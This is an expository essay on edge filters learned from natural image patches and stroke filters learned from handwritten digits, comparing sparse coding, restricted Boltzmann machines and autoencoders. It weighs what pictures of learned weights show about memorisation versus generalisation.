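# Edge filters from natural images and stroke filters from handwritten digits as evidence of local feature learning

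## Background: filters, three kinds of unsupervised model and two sets of images

Unsupervised learning fits a model to unlabeled data. The hidden units of a small unsupervised model trained on patches of photographs usually come to respond to edges. Drawn as a picture, each unit's weights look like a light stripe beside a dark one, at one place and one angle. When the same kind of model is trained on handwritten digits, the weights look like bits of pen stroke. This happens in sparse coding, restricted Boltzmann machines and autoencoders, three families of model with rather different mathematics, and researchers have often taken it as a sign that a model has found the structure of its data instead of storing its training images.

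A unit that holds a piece of a stroke may belong to a model that can compose digits nobody has written before, or to one that has cut its training digits into pieces and can only put the same digits back together. How well we can distinguish these two models by looking at their weights depends on what the weights are and on what the training objective rewards.

### From a patch of image to a filter

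A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness per pixel. Reading the grid row by row turns it into a list, which is a point in a space with one axis for each pixel. Any pixel order works as long as it is the same for every image. *Natural Image Statistics* (Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer, 2009) uses this representation throughout. An image of 256 by 256 pixels is a point in a space of 65,536 dimensions, and a collection of images is a cloud of points. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space, and a point drawn at random from it looks like television static.

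A hidden unit is a number that the model computes from the image. In the simplest case the unit has one weight for each pixel, multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the products. This is a dot product:

$$s=\sum_{x,y}W(x,y)\,I(x,y)$$

For example, a unit connected to a patch of three by three pixels might have a weight of −1 on each pixel of the left column, 0 on the middle column and +1 on the right column. If every row of the patch has the values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so that the patch brightens from left to right, each row contributes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the unit's value is 2.4. Reversing the patch, so that it darkens from left to right, gives −2.4. A uniformly grey patch gives 0, as does a patch that brightens from top to bottom, because the left and right columns cancel. The unit therefore detects vertical edges, and the sign of its value shows which side is brighter.

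A hidden unit's filter is the set of weights connecting it to the input pixels. Each pixel has one weight, so we can display the weights as an image, usually with black for negative, mid-grey for zero and white for positive. If the unit computes a dot product, this image shows the pattern that produces the largest response among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values.

Most people stretch each picture of a unit's weights to fill the whole grey scale, as Olshausen and Field did with their edge-like patterns from photographs in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996). This hides how strong the weights are, so a unit with weights a hundred times weaker than its neighbour's can look just as crisp. Even for a single linear filter, Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that inspecting the weights is usually not enough to interpret what the filter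 does to an image. They recommend working out which spatial frequencies (fine or coarse patterns of light and dark) it lets through.

### Filter, basis function, receptive field

The dot product runs from the image to the unit. Many models also run from the units back to the image, and the weights for the return trip can be different ones. An image is then a weighted sum of fixed patterns,

$$I(x,y)=\sum_i A_i(x,y)\,s_i ,$$

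where $A_i$ is the basis function of unit $i$, the pattern that the unit adds to a reconstruction in proportion to its activity $s_i$. With as many basis functions as pixels and no redundancy among them, each image fixes the activities uniquely, and each activity is again a dot product with some filter $W_i$.

A unit's filter and its basis function can look very different. Suppose that images have only two pixels and that the basis functions are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The image (3, 2) is then one copy of (1, 0) plus two copies of (1, 1). For any image, the activity of the unit with basis function (1, 0) is the left pixel minus the right pixel, so its filter is (1, −1), a tiny edge detector, even though its basis function is a single bright pixel. Filters and basis functions are the same when the basis functions are orthogonal and of unit length. Otherwise, a caption that reads only "learned features"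 leaves it unclear which of the two is shown.

The receptive field of a nerve cell in the visual system is the part of the visual field where light changes the cell's firing rate and, by extension, the pattern that makes the cell fire most. Physiologists often estimate it by showing the animal random noise and averaging the noise images that triggered a spike. An experimenter can measure an artificial unit's receptive field in a similar way, by lighting up one pixel at a time and recording the response. This recovers the filter of a unit that computes a plain dot product, but it may not when units interact with one another, as in sparse coding.

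### The Gabor function

The standard description of an edge-like filter is the Gabor function, a wave under a bell-shaped envelope. For vertical stripes centred on the origin, Hyvärinen and colleagues write it as

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{d}\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(\omega x+\psi).$$

The exponential is the envelope, with width $\sigma_x$ across the stripes and $\sigma_y$ along them. The frequency $\omega$ sets how fine the stripes are, and one full cycle of light and dark takes $2\pi/\omega$ pixels. The phase $\psi$ shifts the wave relative to the envelope. At $\psi=0$ the filter has a light bar in the middle with dark flanks, and at $\psi=\pi/2$ it has a boundary between light and dark in the middle, which makes it an edge detector. The constant $d$ scales the whole filter. Replacing $x$ with $x\cos\alpha+y\sin\alpha$ and $y$ with $-x\sin\alpha+y\cos\alpha$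 turns the filter by an angle $\alpha$. Subtracting the coordinates of a new centre before this replacement also moves the filter there.

These parameters trade off against each other. A narrow envelope fits only about one cycle of the wave, so the filter responds to a broad range of frequencies. A filter that responds only to a narrow range of angles has to be long, so it locates features less precisely.

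Gabor functions came into this subject from physiology, where they describe fairly well the receptive fields of simple cells. These are nerve cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to bars and edges at a preferred orientation. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered them in the late 1950s. Olshausen and Field were trying to explain simple cells, which is why much of the vocabulary for artificial units comes from the study of animals.

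A local filter has its large weights in a small part of the image. A Gabor-like filter is a local filter that resembles a Gabor function and so responds to an edge or bar at one orientation. A stroke filter looks like a piece of a pen stroke. It is usually local and, unlike a Gabor function, can curve. A template filter looks like a whole training image or an average of several. The boundary between stroke and template filters is not sharp. A handwritten 1 is a single stroke, so the filter of a unit that had stored one particular 1 would look like a stroke filter.

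### Three training objectives

**Sparse coding** starts from the sum of basis functions above. Olshausen and Field look for basis functions $\phi_i$ and activities $a_i$ that make the following cost small:

$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by $\lambda$. For $S$ they tried $|a|$, $\log(1+a^2)$ and $-e^{-a^2}$ (after dividing each $a_i$ by a scaling constant), with similar results. All three functions give lower penalties to sparse codes, in which few hidden units are active for any one image. With $S=|a|$, for instance, activities of 1 and 0 give a total penalty of 1, whereas two activities of about 0.71, which have the same sum of squares, give about 1.41.

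Training alternates between two steps. For each image, the algorithm holds the basis functions fixed and finds the activities that minimise $E$. Then it changes each basis function slightly in the direction of $a_i(I-\hat I)$, averaged over many images, where $\hat I$ is the reconstruction. This adds a little of what the reconstruction missed to the basis function of each active unit. Doubling every basis function and halving every activity would leave the reconstruction unchanged but reduce the penalty, so Olshausen and Field keep adjusting the lengths of the basis functions to hold the variance of the activities steady.

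In this model, a unit's activity depends on the dot product of the image with its basis function, minus what overlapping active units already account for, and the penalty pulls the activity towards zero. A unit's receptive field can therefore differ from its basis function, so Olshausen and Field measured receptive fields separately, using single-pixel spots, and found that they closely resembled the basis functions.

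The competition also allows more units than are needed to represent the image. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, call a code overcomplete when it has more elements than the input has effective dimensions. An overcomplete set of basis functions can represent the same image in many ways, and the sparsity penalty determines which one is used.

**The restricted Boltzmann machine** is a probability distribution. It has a layer of visible units $v_i$, here the pixels, and a layer of hidden units $h_j$, with weights between the layers and none within them. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, set it out for protein sequences, where each visible unit has 21 possible states. With two states, on and off, their formula becomes the usual one for black-and-white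 images:

$$P(v,h)=\frac{1}{Z}e^{-E(v,h)},\qquad E(v,h)=-\sum_i b_i v_i-\sum_j c_j h_j-\sum_{i,j}v_i\,w_{ij}\,h_j$$

Configurations with lower energy have higher probability. The biases $b_i$ and $c_j$ set how readily each unit turns on without input from the others, and $Z$, the sum of $e^{-E}$ over all configurations, makes the probabilities add up to one. Given an image, hidden unit $j$ turns on with probability $1/(1+e^{-(c_j+\sum_i w_{ij}v_i)})$, which again depends on the dot product of the weights and the image. Given the hidden units, each pixel turns on by the same rule, with its own bias and a sum over the hidden units. The weights $w_{ij}$ therefore serve as both filters and basis functions. A picture of a hidden unit's weights shows both what turns the unit on and what it adds to each pixel's input before that input is converted to a probability.

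Training raises the probability of the training images. The change to each weight is proportional to a difference between two averages:

$$\Delta w_{ij}\propto\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}}-\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{model}}$$

The data average is how often pixel $i$ and unit $j$ are on together when the pixels come from training images, and the model average is how often they are on together in samples that the machine generates. If the data average is larger, the weight between them grows. At a maximum the two averages are equal. The model average can't be computed exactly for a machine of useful size because it runs over every possible image, so in practice programs estimate it by sampling the two layers in turn.

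This objective contains no term for sparsity. Tubiana and colleagues stress that, unlike sparse dictionaries or principal component analysis, the machine imposes no explicit condition on the statistics of its hidden units. Whether its filters come out local therefore depends on the data, the type of hidden unit and any extra penalties. For example, if the hidden units are real-valued with a quadratic energy, which makes them Gaussian, rotating the weight vectors among themselves does not change the distribution over images. Infinitely many sets of filters then define the same model, so a single filter has no meaning on its own.

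**The autoencoder** is a network trained to reproduce its input by way of a hidden layer. In its denoising form the network receives a corrupted image and has to return the clean one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, study a small version with one hidden layer:

$$f(x)=W_2\,[W_1^{\top}x]_+,\qquad \min_{W_1,W_2}\ \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big\|f(x_k+\sigma\epsilon)-x_k\big\|^2+\gamma\big(\|W_1\|^2+\|W_2\|^2\big)$$

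The brackets $[\cdot]_+$ set negative values to zero, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ is its strength, and the last term keeps the weights small. Columns of $W_1$ are filters and columns of $W_2$ are basis functions. Setting $\sigma=0$ gives the plain autoencoder.

Without noise, a network with two hidden units per pixel can reconstruct any image perfectly, with one unit carrying the positive part of the pixel and the other the negative part. Each of its filters is then a single dot. With noise added to the input, the same network also passes the noise through, so its expected squared error is $\sigma^2$ per pixel. To reduce that error, its filters must reflect regularities in the images.

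### Covariance, whitening and excess kurtosis

The covariance of two pixels is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the pixels tend to be bright together. Dividing it by the two pixels' standard deviations gives the correlation coefficient, which Hyvärinen and colleagues give as about 0.9 for neighbouring pixels in photographs. The correlation falls as the pixels get farther apart. The covariance matrix lists the covariances of all pairs of pixels.

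Principal component analysis finds the directions in pixel space along which the images vary most. The first principal component is the unit-length filter whose output has the greatest variance, and each later component has the greatest variance among unit-length filters orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and their variances are the eigenvalues. If two components have the same variance, any rotation of the pair is equally valid. Many components of photographs have nearly equal variances, which is why Hyvärinen and colleagues got a visibly different hundredth component from each new sample of patches.

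Whitening rescales the data so that the variables are uncorrelated and every direction has equal variance. One way to do this is to compute the principal components and divide each by its standard deviation. For example, if two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their principal components are the sum and the difference (each divided by $\sqrt2$), with variances 1.9 and 0.1. Whitening divides the sum by 1.38 and the difference by 0.32, which boosts the difference more than fourfold relative to the sum. Edges consist of differences between neighbouring pixels, and without whitening, representing these differences reduces a model's squared error only slightly.

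In whole photographs, the amplitude of a spatial frequency $f$ falls off roughly as $1/f$. Olshausen and Field therefore multiplied each frequency by $f\,e^{-(f/f_0)^4}$, with $f_0$ at 200 cycles per picture. The factor $f$ flattens the spectrum, and the exponential cuts off the finest detail, where the square pixel grid produces artefacts.

Whitening leaves the choice of features wide open, since any rotation of white data is still white. Something other than covariance has to choose among the rotations, and the usual candidate is how sparse the outputs are. The simplest measure is excess kurtosis. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 it is

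$$\text{kurt}(s)=\mathbb{E}[s^4]-3 .$$

A Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of zero, and a variable that is mostly near zero and occasionally large has a positive one. Hyvärinen and colleagues give an example in which $s$ is 0 with probability 0.8 and $\pm\sqrt5$ with probability 0.1 each. The variance is 1, the fourth moment is 5, and the excess kurtosis is 2. If some of the probability moves to intermediate values, so that $s$ is 0 with probability 0.6 and $-2$, $-1$, $1$ and $2$ with probability 0.1 each, the variance is still 1 but the excess kurtosis drops to 0.4.

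Excess kurtosis is sensitive to outliers. Among a thousand values with unit variance, a single value of 10 raises it to at least 7, which would normally count as strongly sparse. Hyvärinen and colleagues prefer functions that grow more slowly, such as the absolute value. Kurtosis also describes one unit's responses to many images, whereas the sparseness of a code concerns the responses of many units to one image. The two kinds of sparseness often occur together, but knowing that a unit is rarely active gives little information about how many others are active at the same moment.

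### Digits and photographs

MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Almost every pixel is close to black or white, with a little grey along the edges of the ink. The digits are centred, so pixels near the corners are blank in practically every image, while pixels in the middle vary a great deal. Whitening divides by the standard deviation, which is zero for a pixel that never changes. Whitening MNIST therefore requires discarding some directions first or adding a small constant before the division.

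Natural image patches are small crops taken at random positions in photographs, usually of scenes such as landscapes and plants. Olshausen and Field cropped patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American Northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Hyvärinen and colleagues mostly use patches of 32 by 32 pixels. They subtract the average brightness from each patch, keep only the first quarter of the principal components, and whiten those. They report that most collections of natural images give similar statistics, so the choice of photographs seems to matter little.

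Random cropping makes every position within a patch statistically alike, so the covariance of two pixels depends only on their relative position. In MNIST, it also depends strongly on where the pixels are in the image. Random cropping also produces many training examples. Ten photographs of that size contain about 2.5 million different, though overlapping, crops of 16 by 16 pixels, far too many for Olshausen and Field's 192 basis functions to have stored one by one. A machine with several hundred hidden units trained on a few hundred digits could store each digit individually.

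### Memorisation and generalisation

Memorisation is the storing of individual training examples so that the model reproduces them. Generalisation is capturing the distribution behind the examples, so that the model handles or generates new ones. For denoisers Zhang and colleagues make the contrast exact. Given a noisy image $y$, the best possible denoiser for a finite training set $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is

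$$f_{\text{emp}}(y)=\frac{\sum_k \mathcal N(y;x_k,\sigma^2 I)\,x_k}{\sum_k \mathcal N(y;x_k,\sigma^2 I)} ,$$

where $\mathcal N(y;x_k,\sigma^2I)$ is the Gaussian density around training image $x_k$. This is an average of the training images, weighted by closeness to $y$, and when the noise is weak it returns more or less the nearest one. A denoiser that does perfectly on its training objective has therefore memorised. One that generalises approximates the corresponding average over the true distribution, and it can do so only by falling short of the optimum on its training set, because of limited size, the way training proceeds, or both.

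The degree of memorisation can also be measured. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) defines a memorisation ratio, the probability of memorisation, which drops from near 1 to near 0 as the training set grows relative to the model.

In this literature, "generalisation" can mean at least three things. A model may have low error on held-out images, which come from the same source as the training images but were not used in training. It may produce samples that are both new and plausible. Or it may learn features that are useful for other data or tasks, such as recognising digits from the hidden units of a model trained without labels.

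A model may reconstruct held-out images accurately, generate new images or help with recognition, and it can do any one of these without the others. A plain autoencoder that copies its input to its output has no error on held-out images, but it has captured none of their structure. A Gaussian distribution fitted to photographs generates new patches, but Hyvärinen and colleagues' samples from one have the smoothness of real patches and little of their other structure. A model that has only stored its training digits can generate nothing new, but the stored digits may be good for recognition, since an unfamiliar 7 tends to look more like a stored 7 than a stored 2. So when someone infers from a set of filters that a model generalises, it matters which of the three abilities they mean.

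Convergence is the finding that models trained on separate samples of the same data give nearly the same outputs. It is evidence against memorisation, because two models that had each stored their own training images would give different outputs wherever those images differ. Testing for convergence requires at least two trained models, whereas filters can be inspected in a single model.

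## What trained models showed: edges from photographs, strokes from digits

The oldest evidence that small models learn edges from photographs and strokes from digits is pictures of their weights. The best-known pictures date from 1996 to 2007. Researchers prepared their images in different ways and plotted either filters or basis functions, but the results look much alike. Some of the papers also include checks that support what the pictures appear to show.

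### Edges from photographs

Olshausen and Field started their 192 basis functions at random values and trained them with about 400,000 presentations of whitened patches. After training, nearly all the basis functions, apart from those with the lowest spatial frequencies, were confined to a small part of the patch and had one orientation and one band of frequencies. For comparison, Olshausen and Field computed the principal components of 8-by-8-pixel patches. These were waves that filled the whole patch.

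The first few principal components were oriented, but an oriented filter is not enough to show that a model has picked up the edges in its training images. Olshausen and Field also computed principal components from images that had the same amplitude as photographs at every spatial frequency but random phases, so the waves no longer lined up to form edges. The components looked identical to those from photographs. Training sparse coding on the same scrambled images would have been more telling, but their paper reports no such run.

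Olshausen and Field trained sparse coding on three kinds of artificial image with known components: single bright pixels, gratings that filled the patch, and overlapping Gabor functions. Each image contained only a few components, and the learned basis functions matched them in all three cases. Since the algorithm learned gratings that filled the patch, sparse coding does not force filters to be local. The locality of the filters learned from photographs must come from the photographs or their preprocessing.

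Training also made the code sparser. The excess kurtosis of the activities rose from 7 to 20, at a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. It was already 7 before training because the penalty on activity makes any code sparse, even one with random basis functions. A high kurtosis is therefore hard to interpret without the value for an untrained model.

A second method, independent component analysis, uses as many basis functions as there are pixels and looks for filters with statistically independent outputs, meaning that the value of one output gives no information about the others. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, applied it to 17,595 whitened patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees and leaves. Their algorithm passes each output through an S-shaped function and changes the weights to spread the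 results as evenly as possible over their joint range. Most of the 144 filters were local and oriented. One responded to the average brightness of the patch, and some were tiny checkerboards. The mean excess kurtosis of the outputs was 10.04, compared with 3.74 for principal components and 4.5 for whitening alone. They got similar filters when they started from random weights and when they skipped the whitening, though training then took much longer.

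On the original photographs, Bell and Sejnowski's filters were local, but the matching basis functions stretched across the patch and looked like the edges one might see in an image of that size. When they ran the same algorithm on Olshausen and Field's preprocessed photographs, they got local basis functions at several scales, like those of sparse coding. So whether a picture shows small Gabor patches or long edges can depend on the preprocessing as well as on whether it shows filters or basis functions.

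Restricted Boltzmann machines were harder to train to this result. Most researchers who had tried ordinary ones on photographs got diffuse weights with no clear position or orientation. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, added a penalty that keeps each hidden unit off most of the time. For $m$ training images they minimised

$$-\sum_{l=1}^{m}\log P(v^{(l)})+\lambda\sum_j\Big(p-\frac1m\sum_{l=1}^{m}\mathbb E\big[h_j\mid v^{(l)}\big]\Big)^2 ,$$

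where the first term is the usual objective and the second pulls the average activity of every hidden unit towards a low level $p$. With $p=0.02$, a unit should be on for about one patch in fifty. They trained 400 hidden units on 100,000 patches of 14 by 14 pixels from 2,000 photographs and got oriented, Gabor-like filters.

In practice, Lee and colleagues used the penalty only to adjust the biases, so it did not make the filters local by directly shrinking the weights. With long training and the right settings, they sometimes got edge filters without the penalty too.

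### Strokes from digits

Lee and colleagues also trained their sparse machine on MNIST. They reduced each digit to its 69 leading principal components, whitened these, and trained 200 hidden units. They wrote that many of the results "roughly represent" strokes, and they got similar results without whitening. To draw the weights as images, they multiplied them by the matrix that undoes the whitening, so the pictures show basis functions rather than filters, which would look different.

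Their two experiments differ in patch size, number of units and preprocessing. Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues had made a closer comparison in 2006. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, they trained one algorithm on photographs and on digits with nearly the same settings and hardly any preprocessing.

Their model has an encoder, whose filters $W_C$ compute a code $Z$ from the image $X$, and a decoder, whose basis functions $W_D$ rebuild the image from a sparse version $\bar Z$ of the code. Training minimises

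$$E=\tfrac12\|Z-W_CX\|^2+\tfrac12\|X-W_D\bar Z\|^2 .$$

The first term is small when the encoder predicts the code well, and the second is small when the decoder reconstructs the image well. For each training image, the algorithm starts from the encoder's prediction, adjusts the code to lower $E$, and then slightly changes the encoder and decoder weights while holding the code fixed.

Sparsity comes from the step between $Z$ and $\bar Z$. For the $k$-th training image, unit $i$ passes on

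$$\bar z_i(k)=\frac{\eta\,e^{\beta z_i(k)}}{\eta\,e^{\beta z_i(k)}+(1-\eta)\,\zeta_i(k-1)} ,$$

where $\zeta_i$ is a running average of $e^{\beta z_i}$ over earlier images. The output is close to 1 only if the unit's value is far above what is usual for that unit. Take $\beta=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the settings for digits, and a unit whose running average is 1. A value of 0 then gives an output of 0.01, a value of 4.6 gives about 0.5, and a value of 7 gives about 0.92. This makes each unit rarely active over the course of many images. It puts no direct limit on how many units are active for one image.

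Ranzato and colleagues trained on 100,000 patches of photographs, each 12 by 12 pixels. They subtracted the average brightness of the whole collection and divided by a constant, but did not whiten the patches. They used 200 units, which they estimated to be about twice the effective number of dimensions, and set $\eta$ to 0.02. After less than half an hour of training, the filters were local and varied in orientation, frequency and size. Ranzato and colleagues describe them as similar to Gabor functions but more localised. The encoder filters and decoder basis functions were nearly identical up to a scale factor.

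For the digits, Ranzato and colleagues used all 60,000 MNIST training images at full size and only divided the pixel values by 255. They used 196 units, fewer than the 784 pixels, but the code still counts as overcomplete because the digits vary in far fewer than 784 directions. Some of the resulting filters were straight strokes and others were curly. Because the outputs $\bar z_i$ are positive and mostly near zero, the decoder builds a digit by adding a few strokes together and never subtracts one. For example, it reconstructed a randomly chosen test digit from fewer than ten basis functions, each with a coefficient of 1 or 0.8.

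The learning rule hardly changed between the two runs, so the difference between edges and strokes must come mostly from the images. But the photographic patches were random crops, whereas the digits were whole, centred images more than five times as large. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of what the images depict from the effect of how they were cropped.

The learning rule used by Ranzato and colleagues also favours local filters, whatever the images, because it penalises the absolute size of the weights. They added this penalty partly to encourage the filters to localise. It drives weights that contribute little to exactly zero, so a filter that needs only one corner of the image loses its weights elsewhere. They report no run without the penalty, so the small extent of their filters is weaker evidence of local feature learning than it is in the work of Lee and colleagues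 or Olshausen and Field. The penalty cannot explain why the filters were oriented or why the digits gave curves.

The model reconstructed a test digit it had not seen in training, which is one kind of generalisation, but this doesn't show that it could produce a new digit by itself. The decoder will add up any set of strokes, and most random sets would not look like a digit.

### Does the method help with recognition?

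Ranzato and colleagues also tested whether their method helps a network to classify digits. They used a convolutional network, which applies each of its small filters at every position in the image. They trained 50 units on patches of 5 by 5 pixels from MNIST, copied the encoder filters into the first layer of the network, held that layer fixed for the first ten passes through the data and then trained the whole network with labels. An identical network with random initial filters served as the comparison. This is the error on the 10,000 test digits:

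| Training images | Random first layer | First layer from the sparse method |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.01% | 0.89% |
| 60,000 | 0.70% | 0.60% |
| 60,000 plus 550,000 distorted copies | 0.49% | 0.39% |

The learned filters gave lower error each time, and 0.39% was the best result on MNIST at that point, though Ranzato and colleagues say it did not differ significantly from the previous best of 0.40%. The improvements are small. With 60,000 training images, the learned filters reduced the number of misclassified test digits from 70 to 60, and chance alone would shift a count of 70 by about eight in either direction. Each setting has only one result, with no spread over repeated runs. The stroke filters were not part of this comparison, because a patch of 5 by 5 pixels is too small to hold more than a fragment of a stroke.

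In a 2007 follow-up, *Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks*, Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun simplified the model by using the same weights in the encoder and the decoder. They also replaced the running average with the logarithmic penalty on activity that Olshausen and Field had used. They trained the model with 200 units on 20,000 digits and compared it with an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine and principal component analysis, both with codes of the same length. The sparse model learned strokes. The Boltzmann machine learned weights that they said "lack an intuitive interpretation", because each of its hidden units helps represent many different digits.

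They then compared the three codes in two ways. The first was the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of bits needed to store the code. To estimate the bits, they rounded each unit's activity to one of 5 or 256 levels and computed the entropy. Principal components gave the lowest error with 256 levels and the highest with 5. Coarse rounding hardly hurt the Boltzmann machine, probably because its training already relies on noisy on-off units. The sparse model had the best trade-off overall.

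The second comparison used a simple linear classifier trained on the codes, with 10, 100 or 1,000 labelled digits per class. The Boltzmann machine was competitive when labels were scarce, but with more labels the sparse model did best, at an intermediate level of sparsity. The method with the lowest reconstruction error did not have the lowest classification error.

The stroke filters therefore came with a moderate advantage, mostly when labels were plentiful. The Boltzmann machine's weights had no recognizable shapes, yet its code worked well for recognition, generally better than the raw pixels. Someone who saw only the two sets of pictures would probably have guessed a much larger gap.

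Ranzato and colleagues got a more mixed set of filters when they trained the 2007 model, with 128 units, on 30,000 photographic patches of 8 by 8 pixels without subtracting the mean. Some were Gabor-like edge detectors, others were more global, and some responded to average brightness.

They also trained a second model on the codes of the digit model, with only ten units and a stronger sparsity penalty. Traced back to the pixels, the units looked like prototypes of the ten digits, although the model had received no labels. With a different random start, the second model sometimes learned two shapes of 9 and no 4. These templates are averages over many images, built on a layer of stroke filters. A template-like picture of the weights therefore does not prove that a model has stored an individual training image.

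### Comparison with nerve cells

Calling a filter Gabor-like is a judgement by eye. The studies that measured filters most carefully did so to compare them with simple cells in the visual cortex. A model's resemblance to a monkey's cortex is not direct evidence about whether it has memorised its training images, but the measurements show how much the filters called "edge filters" vary.

Olshausen and Field had already reported that their basis functions had an average frequency bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency) and an average length-to-width ratio of 1.3. They called these figures reasonably similar to those for simple cells, which are about 1.5 octaves and 2.

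van Hateren and van der Schaaf, in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, compared whole distributions in 1998. They had 4,212 photographs of woods, open landscapes and towns, took the logarithm of the brightness, and ran independent component analysis many times, typically on 120,000 patches of 18 by 18 pixels. They measured filters and not basis functions, on the grounds that a nerve cell's receptive field corresponds to the weights that extract a component from an image. In four respects, the distributions matched measurements from macaque monkeys: frequency bandwidth, orientation bandwidth, length, and ratio of length to width. In a fifth they clearly did not. Simple cells prefer a wide range of spatial frequencies, whereas nearly all the filters preferred frequencies close to the finest that the pixel grid allows.

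The four matches mean only that a statistical test failed to find a difference. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf used the full variation between image sets as the margin of error for the filters, which makes a difference harder to detect. They also had to rescale the filter lengths to fit the cells, so only the shape of the length distribution can be compared.

Filters learned from photographs of a waterside with grass and reeds were visibly different from those learned from photographs taken inside a wood, and they differed in how narrowly they were tuned to orientation. Hyvärinen and colleagues' view that the choice of photographs matters little holds for the general look of the filters, but the details depend on the photographs used.

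The square pixel grid also affects the orientations of the learned filters. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf found more horizontal and vertical filters than filters at other angles. At least part of this excess came from the grid rather than from horizons and tree trunks in the photographs, because it shrank only somewhat when they rotated every patch by a random angle before training so that no direction could be special.

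In van Hateren and van der Schaaf's early runs, about 30% of the filters had no orientation and covered only a few pixels. They regarded these filters as artefacts of the grid and left them out of the analysis. In later runs they discarded about a quarter of the dimensions of the data before training, and all the filters came out oriented. Bell and Sejnowski had argued instead that very fine detail can carry information about the exact position of a sharp edge, and that there is no reason to remove it as noise. Whichever view is right, the claim that all the filters are edge detectors was true only after some filters or some dimensions of the data had been excluded.

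Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, found a larger discrepancy. He recorded from simple cells in macaques while showing them a rapid sequence of gratings, reconstructed each cell's receptive field from the gratings that preceded its spikes, and fitted a Gabor function to it. He discarded 37 of 107 measurements because the animal's eyes might have moved, which left 70 cells. He then described each shape with two numbers,

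$$n_x=\sigma_x f,\qquad n_y=\sigma_y f ,$$

the width of the envelope across the stripes and its length along them, each multiplied by the frequency $f$ of the wave. These numbers count how many cycles of the wave fit into the envelope in each direction. They stay the same if one moves, turns, enlarges or shrinks the receptive field, so they capture its shape alone. A round blob has values near zero, and a field with several long stripes has large ones.

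The cells spread along a curve from blobs to fields with several stripes. The independent component analysis filters supplied by van Hateren clustered in one small region, so nearly all had the same shape at different positions, angles and sizes. The sparse coding receptive fields supplied by Olshausen were more varied. The filters and fields in both sets had more stripes than most of the cells, and neither set contained many blobs. Ringach warned against rejecting the theories on this basis, since the predicted shapes depend on the preprocessing, the choice of images and the algorithm, and nobody had explored those dependencies thoroughly.

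Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced the mismatch to the sparsity penalty. Olshausen and Field's penalty limits the total amount of activity and lets many units be slightly active. Rehn and Sommer put a fixed price $\theta$ on each active unit, however strong its activity:

$$E=\tfrac12\|x-\hat x\|^2+\theta\cdot(\text{number of active units}).$$

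With basis functions of unit length, a single unit with activity $a$ can lower the reconstruction error by at most $a^2/2$. It is worth switching on only if this reduction exceeds $\theta$, that is, $|a|>\sqrt{2\theta}$. At the paper's setting of $\theta=0.31$, the threshold is about 0.79, so weak activity is set to zero and each image is represented by a small set of strongly active units.

Rehn and Sommer trained this model and a version of Olshausen and Field's on the same kind of whitened patches, 16 by 16 pixels, with three times as many units as input dimensions. Their model produced blobs, edge detectors and fields with many stripes, in proportions close to those in Ringach's data, while the older model again produced mostly edge detectors. They attribute the difference to their model having so few units active at a time, which makes each unit specialise in a small, tightly selected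 set of patches.

However, they had picked the value of $\theta$ for each model by finding the closest match to the monkey data. The older model was tuned the same way and still failed, so the comparison between the two is fair, but the agreement with the cells is partly a result of the tuning. Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, similarly objected that earlier models that add up their basis functions yielded many blobs only at particular settings. Their own model accounts for near objects hiding far ones. Where two basis functions overlap, it uses the stronger value at each pixel instead of the sum. It produced many more blobs than the additive models in every test they ran, including when sparsity was fixed at the same level. But switching between two standard ways of preprocessing the photographs also changed the proportion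 of blobs and the shapes of the Gabor-like filters.

All these models learn mostly oriented, local filters from photographs, even though they are built on different assumptions about what an image is made of and what a good code is. Edges are therefore a robust result of training on photographs, but a poor way to tell one model from another. Bornschein and colleagues had to measure the proportions of blobs to separate their two accounts of how parts of an image combine, because a general resemblance to edges was not enough.

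### What one can learn from looking

Judging a model by its filters requires seeing all of them, but several of these papers show only some.

| Study | Training images | Units | What the pictures contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field | photographs | 192 | all basis functions |
| Bell and Sejnowski | photographs | 144 | a chosen subset, then all filters at lower resolution |
| Ranzato and colleagues, 2006 | photographs | 200 | all basis functions |
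| Ranzato and colleagues, 2006 | digits | 196 | a random subset of filters |
| Ranzato and colleagues, 2007 | digits | 200 | a random selection of filters |
| Ranzato and colleagues, 2007 | photographs | 128 | some filters, with no selection rule stated |
| Lee and colleagues | photographs | 400 | all basis functions |

A random subset of filters shows what a typical filter looks like, but it is a poor way to look for memorisation, which may affect only a few units. If 5 of 196 units had stored whole digits, a random display of 50 filters would miss all five about a quarter of the time.

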